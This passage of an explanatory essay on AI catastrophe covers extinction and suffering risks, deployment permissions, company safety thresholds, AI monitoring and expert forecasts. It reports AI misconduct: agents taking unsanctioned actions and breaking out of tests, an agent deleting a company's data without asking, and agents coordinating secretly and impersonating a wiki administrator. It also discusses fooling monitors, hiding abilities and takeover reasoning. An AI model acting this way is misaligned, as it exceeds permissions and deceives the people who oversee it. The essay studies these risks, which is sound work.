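In every scenario, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep operating without human maintainers. Vermeer says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but thinks it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

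*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that a superintelligence would not be limited to RAND's three methods and could take control first and kill people later. In 1940, for example, the Netherlands surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population. An AI that gained control in a similar way could then kill the remaining people over any length of time.

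The Dutch example shows that conquest may require few deaths, although the German army had already invaded by then. The example doesn't show how an AI would get into such a position. One commenter also complains that the reply names no extinction method that RAND missed.

RAND and MIRI disagree less than they seem to, because RAND mostly describes the stage when an AI still depends on people, and MIRI the stage after a takeover. While people still run the power stations, an AI that killed them would soon lose its electricity, and the obstacles RAND describes are serious. After a takeover, with machines maintaining other machines, most of those obstacles would disappear, and extinction could be a side effect of industry. RAND's findings are therefore good evidence that extinction would be hard for an AI that still depends on people, but weak evidence about what would happen once it did not.

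### What counts as worse than extinction

People often say that some fates are worse than death. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites a survey in which most hospital patients with severe illnesses said that being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Such answers are predictions, and people may cope better than they expect. But some people choose euthanasia where it is legal, which is stronger evidence that a life can seem worse than no life to the person living it.

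Sotala and Gloor apply the same idea to civilisations, and give examples for the "hellish" column that Bostrom left empty. They define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on a far larger scale than everything people and animals have suffered so far. They distinguish three kinds of outcome, which fit the ladder differently.

| Outcome | Definition | Level 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomical suffering | At some time, part of the population suffers so much that the total far exceeds all past suffering | Not necessarily, because most lives may be happy |
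| Net suffering | At some time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones | Only if it lasts |
| Pan-generational net suffering | Among all the people who will ever live, more have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones | Yes |

A mostly happy future could still contain an s-risk because it could hold so many minds. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate by Bostrom that a single star could support 10^25 minds. If one in a billion of them lived in torment, that would be 10^16 minds, about 85,000 times the number of humans ever born.

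The term "s-risk" is therefore broader than level 5, which covers only lasting futures in which suffering dominates. On many views, a flourishing civilisation in which one mind in a billion suffers has not lost most of its potential, so not every s-risk is an existential risk, although Grey and Segerie classify them all that way.

### How such a future could come about

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several routes. The organisation used to be called the Foundational Research Institute, where Sotala and Gloor worked, so its account is not fully independent of theirs.

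Conflict between AI systems is one way an outcome worse than extinction could come about. If two powerful systems with different goals competed for the same resources, one might threaten to create suffering that the other aims to prevent, to win a concession. If the threat failed, the first system might carry it out so that others would believe its next one. Neither system would need to value suffering for its own sake. Both would be worse off if the threat were carried out, which gives them a strong reason to reach an agreement, but human governments have similar reasons to avoid war and still fight.

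A cruel ruler could also cause suffering on purpose. Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who enjoy hurting others may be unusually good at gaining power. Other rulers might inflict extreme punishments because they believe wrongdoers deserve to suffer. If loyal AI forces kept either kind of ruler in power, the suffering could continue indefinitely, and the ruler could also create digital minds to punish.

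Suffering could also be a by-product of useful work or research. If digital minds can feel, their owners might make vast numbers of them work in terrible conditions, or create and discard them in scientific simulations. Factory farming is the closest precedent. Farmers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, and few of the people who bought the meat wanted the animals to suffer.

A fourth route is a "near miss" in alignment. A random goal would probably have nothing to do with suffering, but an AI that developers had almost managed to align would have a goal that involves suffering, and a small error might make it increase suffering instead of reducing it. A bug at OpenAI once caused a harmless version of this problem, in which a language model was trained to produce as much as possible of the kind of text people had rated badly. Near misses complicate the case for alignment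 research, because work that makes extinction less likely could make this error more likely.

### Doubts about likelihood

The route through digital minds depends on whether software can suffer, and philosophers disagree about that. Even if it can, the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that an s-risk from digital labour is unlikely if people can easily design minds that do not suffer. Engineers might have a reason to do so if contented minds were more productive.

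There is also no direct evidence that suffering on this scale will occur, and most people and organisations have goals other than causing pain. A future dominated by suffering would need enormous resources and some lasting reason to use them badly. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks were comparable to extinction in both probability and severity. The Center on Long-Term Risk now considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction, which seems more reasonable.

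S-risks may deserve effort despite their low probability, because almost nobody studies them and a few people may therefore be able to do a lot. But it is hard to know which actions would help. Center on Long-Term Risk suggests looking for near-future events that could lock in bad conditions, since their effects are easier to predict than those of small changes over thousands of years. The arrival of an AI that can protect its own goals from change would be such an event.

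### Does the order of the levels hold?

Level 5 is worse than level 4 by definition, because it includes only futures that are worse than no future at all. People disagree about which futures those are.

Classical utilitarians add up happiness and subtract suffering. On a simplified scale from Sotala and Gloor, a mostly happy life counts as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and no life as 0. A future with 60 happy lives for every 40 unhappy ones scores +20 per hundred lives, so it is better than extinction. If the proportions are reversed, it scores −20 and belongs at level 5.

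Other views put many more futures at level 5:

- Negative utilitarians give absolute priority to preventing suffering, or at least intense suffering. They may consider extinction better than a future with 99 happy lives for every life of torment.
- Some people believe that no amount of happiness can make up for torture, even if they would accept milder suffering for the sake of other benefits.
- Supporters of the "Asymmetry" hold that creating a miserable life is bad, while creating a happy one is at best neutral. In the 60-to-40 future, they would count the 40 unhappy lives against it and give little or no credit for the 60 happy ones. They can still regard extinction as terrible for the people it kills.

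Rights-based theories are harder to apply. Killing everyone and keeping everyone in torment would both violate people's rights, but a list of rights does not by itself show which violation is worse.

The order of levels 3 and 4 depends more on whose interests count. For people alive today, extinction is far worse than a comfortable life under AI rule, because it would kill all of them. For someone who cares mainly about the total value of the future, the gap may be tiny. If a flourishing future would be worth 1 million units and a comfortable but powerless humanity would achieve only one, extinction loses 1 million units and disempowerment loses 999,999. This is why Bostrom can treat the two as about equally serious.

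The order can even reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human descendants or other successors might continue civilisation after the human species is gone. If those successors had rich and happy lives, someone who does not care whether they are human might prefer that future to one in which a few human survivors could never rebuild civilisation. Negative utilitarians might also prefer extinction to many futures at level 3, because extinction would end human suffering.

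People who rank these outcomes differently can still agree on much practical work. Sotala and Gloor recommend looking for measures that reduce the risk of extinction without increasing the risk of astronomical suffering, or vice versa. The Center on Long-Term Risk's leading example is research on how powerful AI systems could avoid destructive conflict with one another. Alignment research is a less certain case because it could prevent a takeover but could also give a cruel ruler an obedient AI.

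## How capability and deployment set the level that can be reached

One of RAND's four requirements for extinction is control of important physical systems, which an AI might have simply because people connected it to them. Deployment matters at less severe levels too. A model's capability limits the harm it could do, but the level it can reach also depends on what it has access to, how much it does before anyone checks, how widely people use it and how good the safeguards are.

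Internet access and safeguards can change while the model stays the same. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 test runs. It had internet access and lacked the cyber safeguards of released models. Without the connection, it could not have reached anyone outside the test. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for one chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Anthropic had overestimated the protection around its models, whose capabilities had not increased.

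Rare behaviour becomes a regular event when a model is widely used. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in ten million tasks. A developer that tests it on one million tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no serious harm. If customers then give it a billion tasks a day, it will do something seriously harmful about 100 times a day.

### Different catastrophes at different stages

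In 2018, Turchin and Denkenberger made an early attempt to link an AI's power to the disasters it could cause. Their paper, *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, argues that different catastrophes dominate at each of three stages of AI power. It counts only disasters that end civilisation or kill everyone, so it leaves out level 1.

| Stage | The AI | Typical catastrophes |
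|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Strong in a few areas, dependent on people and unable to improve itself | Terrorists use it to make a pathogen; a computer virus with some AI takes over machines worldwide; a robotic army acts on a mistaken command |
| Young | Slightly above human ability, improving itself and fighting for its survival | It kills people to gain power, causes a disaster in order to escape, or helps somebody blackmail the world |
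| Mature | In control of the Earth | It pursues a worthless goal, misunderstands human values, fights a rival AI or stops working |

Turchin and Denkenberger expected the danger to peak between the first self-improving AI and AI's gaining global power. They also noted that viruses with narrow AI would become more dangerous if superintelligence arrived late, because people would have connected more hazardous machines by then. That point is about deployment rather than ability, and it still holds. Their timeline is outdated, since it relied on a 2017 survey in which human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by 2061.

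The three stages also rest on the assumption that an AI acquires its powers in roughly this order. Today's systems mix the first two. They help develop their successors, which resembles the start of the "young" stage, but they still depend on people for electricity and computers, as narrow AI does. Preparing for one stage at a time would therefore be a mistake.

### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

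In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale that separates how well a system performs from how independently it works. The published version, *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), compares AI with adults who have the relevant skill and rates narrow and general systems separately. A general system's rating is the minimum level it achieves on most non-physical tasks, so a few brilliant results do not raise it.

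| Performance level | Standard | Risks they link to general systems at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Mostly human misuse, and errors in carrying out tasks |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Much the same |
| 3. Expert | In the top 10 per cent of skilled adults | Job losses and economic disruption |
| 4. Exceptional | In the top 1 per cent | Existential risks, for example from an AI that deceives its operators |
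| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | The same, plus a large military advantage for the country that gets there first |

Greater capability also removes some risks, since an expert system makes fewer mistakes than a competent one. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging overall but Competent at short essays and simple programming.

They rate autonomy on a separate scale, by the role that people give the system.

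| Autonomy level | Division of work | Example risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | A human does everything | No new ones |
| 1. Tool | A human controls the task and automates small parts of it | People lose skills |
| 2. Consultant | AI does substantial work when a human asks | Too much trust, targeted manipulation |
| 3. Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals | Emotional attachment to AI, rapid social change |
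| 4. Expert | AI leads and a human gives guidance | Mass job losses, widespread loss of purpose |
| 5. Agent | AI works on its own | Misalignment, concentration of power |

Morris and colleagues say that capability "unlocks" autonomy without requiring it, so a company could use a superhuman system only as a consultant. They expected full autonomy to become practical around the Exceptional level. In defining an agent, they also assume that the AI acts as people intend without constant oversight and consults them when necessary.

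Companies have given AI agents autonomy before the agents' performance reached a matching level. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data could act alone but lacked the judgement to ask first. The two scales are still useful, but the risks at the top of the autonomy scale can appear well before AI reaches the top of the performance scale.

### Where the systems of 2026 stand

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures capability partly by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. It is now up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's programming and optimisation tasks,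 models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

In its June progress report, METR (2026) says that agents can recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks.

Models are weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at such tasks too. METR rates recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, whereas a year ago models were clearly below it.

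The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human completion times behind METR's figures. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

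On Google DeepMind's scale, the best public models are probably at least Competent AGI, and Expert or better at many tasks with checkable answers. This unevenness matters for safety because a system could become very good at finding software flaws while it is still bad at judging when to leave them alone.

### How much capability a catastrophe needs

An AI can be extremely dangerous without being superhuman at everything. Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for technological and other advantages large enough for "complete world domination". Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* adds a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. Sotala counts a risk as catastrophic if it might seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill at least ten million people.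 A major strategic advantage therefore puts level 2 within reach, and a decisive one could lead to levels 3, 4 or 5.

Domination is harder than causing a catastrophe because the AI has to overcome every serious opponent and then stop them from recovering. To cause a catastrophe, it only needs to get past the world's defences once, perhaps in a single field such as biological weapons, cyberattack or social manipulation. Sotala calls such abilities "crucial capabilities". How strong such a capability must be depends on the defences. The same skill at designing pathogens is much more dangerous in a world that develops vaccines slowly.

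A system with enough access could cause severe harm with only ordinary ability. Sotala points out that whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with no more than human intelligence.

An AI might also act long before it was likely to win. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of taking over the world today and would have a 20 per cent chance next year, but a rival AI has a 90 per cent chance of striking first. If it waits, its chance is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2 per cent. An AI that cared only about taking over would act now. It would probably fail, but even a failed attempt could kill millions. Sotala adds that such a disaster could weaken institutions and make the next out-of-control system harder to stop.

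Level 3 may not require a decisive advantage if people hand over power voluntarily. Sotala imagines an AI that is officially confined to advising a company. Its advice has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by rejecting it, and in practice the AI runs the company.

### Context, affordances and permissions

Researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI cause a serious loss of control, or how much of each it would need. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend starting with three things people can already control.

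- **Deployment context** is the combination of the place where an AI works and the job it does there. An AI that transcribes old documents for an army is much less dangerous than one that helps the same army select targets.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world, such as internet access, an email account or the means to run code.
- **Permissions** are the actions that people authorise it to take with those resources. An AI may be able to open a social media site, for example, but have permission only to read posts, not to publish them.

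A context is "high-stakes" if a malfunction could do severe damage and spread before people could respond. Stix and colleagues give critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as examples. They advise giving an AI only the affordances and permissions that its task requires, and ruling out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

Limiting an AI system's access would prevent many accidents at little cost, without anyone having to predict the system's abilities first. But it makes AI less useful, so competition will push companies to relax the limits. A more capable system might also persuade people to give it more access, or find a way around the restrictions. A written rule does not stop an agent that ignores it. The 2026 break-ins happened even though the models' instructions described a closed simulation.

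Stix and colleagues expect society to eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, everything they need to cause a loss of control. Either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could then trigger one, so solving alignment would not make every deployment safe.

### One model in three jobs

Suppose three organisations use the same model. One offers it to the public as a chat assistant. An electricity company uses it as an agent to help run a regional grid. The model's developer uses it as an AI researcher to help build the next model.

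| | Chat assistant | Agent in a power company | AI researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordances | Text on a user's screen | Sensor readings and control software | Computing clusters, training data and model code |
| Permissions | Answer questions | Recommend changes to the grid, or make them | Run experiments and edit code |
| Main protections | Filters, and the difficulty of acting on advice | Engineers, manual controls and neighbouring grids | Code review, monitoring and tests of the next model |
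| Highest level it could plausibly help cause | 2, through misuse | 1, or 2 if many companies fail together | 3 or above, through a more capable successor |

The chat assistant cannot take physical action by itself, so most of its mistakes stay at level 1. Its danger comes from how many people use it and what a few of them want to do. If its filters fail, it might give someone the knowledge they lack for a biological attack, though that person would still have to make and release the pathogen.

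At the power company, the agent's permissions make the greatest difference. An engineer may catch a mistake if the agent can only recommend changes, but if it can disconnect lines itself, a mistake could black out a region before anyone reads the alert. Staff could probably restore power by hand, which would keep the harm at level 1. The danger is greater if dozens of companies use the same model and it makes the same mistake during a cold spell.

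The AI researcher can affect systems that do not exist yet, even though it has no contact with the public and may look like the safest of the three. If it weakens a safety test or leaves a flaw in the training data, the next model could carry the problem into millions of other deployments, including those at power companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats catastrophic harm from misalignment as more likely to come from use within the company than from outside use. Barak also argues that failures have more opportunities to go unnoticed in closed deployments than in products that millions of people can examine.

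The third job already exists in part, since OpenAI's employees assign real work to its models. According to Newsroom America, the company reports that the models do worse on this work than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about what the gap means.

The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate properly.

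### Capability thresholds in company frameworks

Developers' safety frameworks use a model's capabilities as a stand-in for harm, because developers cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out how dangerous the model is. The wording of the capability thresholds varies widely, as the thresholds for AI research show.

| Company and version | Threshold | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | The model can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | Ability to do a job |
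| Google DeepMind, 2025 | People have used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than in the past | An effect that has already happened |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": the model helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would | Usefulness to staff |

Stix and colleagues quote the Anthropic and Google DeepMind wording. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on deployment as well as capability, because a model that nobody uses for research cannot meet it. The company could therefore confirm that a model had crossed the threshold only after the acceleration had begun. OpenAI connects its thresholds to harm more directly. A "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. A harm that OpenAI counts as severe could still be at level 1 or level 2.

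These thresholds are also hard to apply. By August 2026, Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had become too easy to show differences between its strongest models, according to the *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* commentary. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, yet METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. A warning threshold should come before the danger, so crossing one is weak evidence of how much harm a model could cause now.

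Capability thresholds can also understate risk. Companies usually assess capabilities one at a time, while a disaster might need moderate levels of several. A model below every threshold could combine fairly good hacking with fairly good persuasion, or have too much access to one important system. Gradual disempowerment may not require any single dangerous ability, since ordinary competence at millions of jobs could be enough.

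Companies can also change their thresholds and what they commit to do when a model crosses one. Anthropic updated its thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its two risk reports of 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays Nathan Calvin's criticism that the third version of the company's policy abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility may be necessary when a threshold turns out to be badly chosen, but outsiders can less easily predict what the company will do when a model crosses one.

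### A safety argument that weakens as AI improves

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's conclusion that catastrophic risk from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the conclusion was probably correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

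The review was fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions. None of this makes their criticism less credible, because a company has little reason to allow the publication of unfair criticism of itself.

If the risk is low because models have limited capability, that is reassuring only while those limits last. At one doubling every 3.6 months, time horizons would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, or nearly seven working weeks. Nobody knows whether the trend will continue, or at what horizon a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, but developers are trying hard to remove these limits on capability. To keep the risk low, they would then need much better evidence of alignment, or safeguards that work against more capable systems.

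That evidence may be hard to get in time. Anthropic says its own assessment is limited partly because models may be hiding abilities, may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and may suddenly develop dangerous abilities or tendencies as they grow. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead. A low rating in July is therefore weak evidence about models released in December.

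### Is misalignment "bounded"?

Barak sees reason to hope that safeguards can keep up because present models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures remain related to the task. A model may cheat at a task, misunderstand it or pursue it too eagerly, but it does not secretly work towards a long-term goal of its own while pretending to do what people asked.

If that is correct, developers can use AI to monitor AI. Suppose each of five monitors independently catches half of harmful actions. Together they miss only 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent. If all five secretly shared a goal with the model they were watching, they would miss everything, and adding more monitors would not help. Bounded misalignment would also let developers use their strongest models as monitors instead of weaker ones that they trust more.

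Barak's main evidence is that models can already make long plans and do not seem to use them for scheming. One OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture, and the summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long. The break-ins of 2026 are mostly consistent with this too, since the models were still trying to complete their exercises.

*AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes a less comforting case, in which OpenAI's agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board to collaborate on their tasks. They posed as its administrator by replacing one letter of the username with a nearly identical Cyrillic character. The agents were still trying to solve the problems they had been given, so this could count as bounded. But they cooperated without permission and deceived people, which makes it harder to assume that a model and its monitor would never do the same.

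Monitors can also fail together without conspiring. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation misled the Anthropic monitor, and five copies of that monitor would probably all have made the same mistake. The 3 per cent figure is therefore far too optimistic for similar monitors.

The apparent absence of scheming is also less reassuring than it looks. Cotra notes that companies' training may have just taught models to do well on alignment tests. Barak accepts that testing for scheming will become harder as models improve, and does not define bounded misalignment precisely or promise that it will last. Bounded misalignment describes many of the known incidents fairly well, but the idea is too uncertain to justify relying on AI monitors alone in a high-stakes deployment.

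Even if Barak is right that a model's aims would be "bounded", the damage it can do may not be. An agent trying to prevent a blackout might override the limits that protect a power station's equipment. Barak is especially concerned about AI research, where each model helps to shape the next, and doubts that misalignment would stay constant across generations. If it grew by 10 per cent each generation, it would be about 2.6 times as great after ten, whereas if it shrank by 10 per cent, about a third would remain. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says this "remains to be seen".

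## How likely each level is judged to be

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they ask people to judge how likely one is. Two of the best-known efforts produced figures for AI catastrophe by 2030 that differ by a factor of at least 60, partly because they involved different people and different questions.

### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries, collected in three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each of the 24 risks had between 34 and 163 raters.

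The forecasts run to September 2030 and cover two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. "Catastrophe" here means harm at the top level of the study's severity scale, which is at least a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable political harm.

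| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% confidence interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 stayed above 5 per cent.

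The confidence intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far those averages might be from the truth. The intervals overlap so much that the order of the top few risks means little.

Mitigations reduced the estimated chance of catastrophe most for competitive dynamics (races between companies or states), where it fell by more than half. For power centralisation, it fell by only about two-fifths. One expert said this was because the organisations developing AI are often the best placed to profit from it, which technical safeguards do not change. But the researchers described the mitigation scenario in a single sentence, so experts may have imagined very different policies. The researchers also could not tell whether the risks that fell furthest are easier to reduce or just started higher.

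The chance of at least one catastrophe depends on how the 24 risks are related, so the individual figures do not establish that a catastrophe is likely. If the risks were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.95^24, or about 71 per cent. If they always occurred together, the chance would be only that of the most likely risk, 12 per cent with mitigations. The experts gave no joint estimate, and the categories overlap. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

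The experts in the study also judged AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable groups, and information, finance and national security the most vulnerable sectors. They assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They agreed less about their top concerns. When each could name three from the whole list, the most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which only 27 per cent named.

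### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about AI catastrophe and AI extinction separately, so its results fit the levels better. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters, about half of them experts and the rest "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. They debated in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others. Hadshar gives the median forecasts in a summary written with the tournament's organisers.

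| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dies within five years) | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

One of the main disputes was over obstacles that RAND later examined, such as the difficulty of killing people in remote places.

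The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of argument changed few forecasters' minds. Those who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pathogens. This suggests that forecasters' estimates depend on their general outlook as well as on the evidence about AI.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of the risk. The top fifth of AI experts gave a median of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for all AI experts. But the top fifth was only five people, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting other participants' answers are also good at predicting the next 80 years.

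### Why the two sets of figures differ

For 2030, the Delphi experts gave a probability of 21.5 per cent for dangerous capabilities alone, while the tournament's AI experts gave 0.35 per cent for all AI catastrophes together. The tournament's forecasters were looking eight years ahead and the Delphi experts only five, so the length of the forecast doesn't explain why the Delphi figure is higher. Forecast length does matter when comparing a Delphi figure for 2030 with a tournament figure for 2100.

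The difference in definitions explains much more. The tournament's threshold for deaths was about 800 times the Delphi study's, and only the Delphi study counted financial and political damage.

Another difference is that the Delphi percentages are means and the tournament's are medians. A few very high answers can raise a mean a lot. If nine people say 1 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the mean is 9.9 per cent and the median is 1 per cent.

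Finally, the panels differed. The Delphi experts specialised in AI risk, and some had volunteered through a public form. The researchers acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other AI experts, and that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. The tournament stopped taking forecasts a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants had seen much less of what AI can do.

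### The 2026 expert panel

A newer project, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey, is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). It repeatedly questions the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that this can help distinguish real changes of mind from noise.

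In May and June 2026, the panel considered a much smaller disaster, a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this a 62 per cent chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters thought that, if it happened, it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of 15 to 18 per cent by 2031.

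That is lower than the Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities alone, although the Delphi threshold for deaths is 20,000 times as high. This may be partly because the panel had to imagine one event, while the Delphi experts could count harm that builds up slowly. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the panel's experts expect $46 billion in 2031 even if AI progress is slow. Five years of such losses come to well over $100 billion. A Delphi expert who blamed AI for much of this could therefore rate the harm "catastrophic" without assuming any deaths. Differences in who was on each panel probably explain the rest of the gap. The Delphi percentages seem more useful for comparing risks than for estimating the chance of mass death.

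The LEAP panel also forecast the likelihood of AI catastrophe, using the tournament's threshold, under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

| AI progress by 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
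| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These are the experts' medians. Their overall estimate should lie between the two rows, and the more likely they think rapid progress is, the closer it should be to the lower row. The slow scenario already looks too slow for software work, since METR finds that models usually match or beat skilled people on its programming tasks. It may still be realistic for physical work.

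Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and lead to protective laws.

One question came closer to the political harms at level 3. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Level 3 requires such a change to be permanent, and the panel did not estimate how likely that is.

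### How the forecasts have fared

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems achieved gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

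Both groups greatly overestimated how fast green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air would advance. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen.

The institute found no significant link between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The record so far therefore gives no good reason to trust the worried forecasters over the sceptics, or vice versa.

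It does cast doubt on one part of the sceptics' forecasts, their estimate of how soon AGI will arrive. Hadshar reports that in a survey after the tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent if AGI arrived by 2070. The same people's forecast without that condition was 0.225 per cent. If nearly all the risk depends on AGI arriving by 2070, they were giving that a chance of roughly 0.225 / 1, or 22 per cent. This is approximate, because medians do not divide exactly and the two questions were worded slightly differently.

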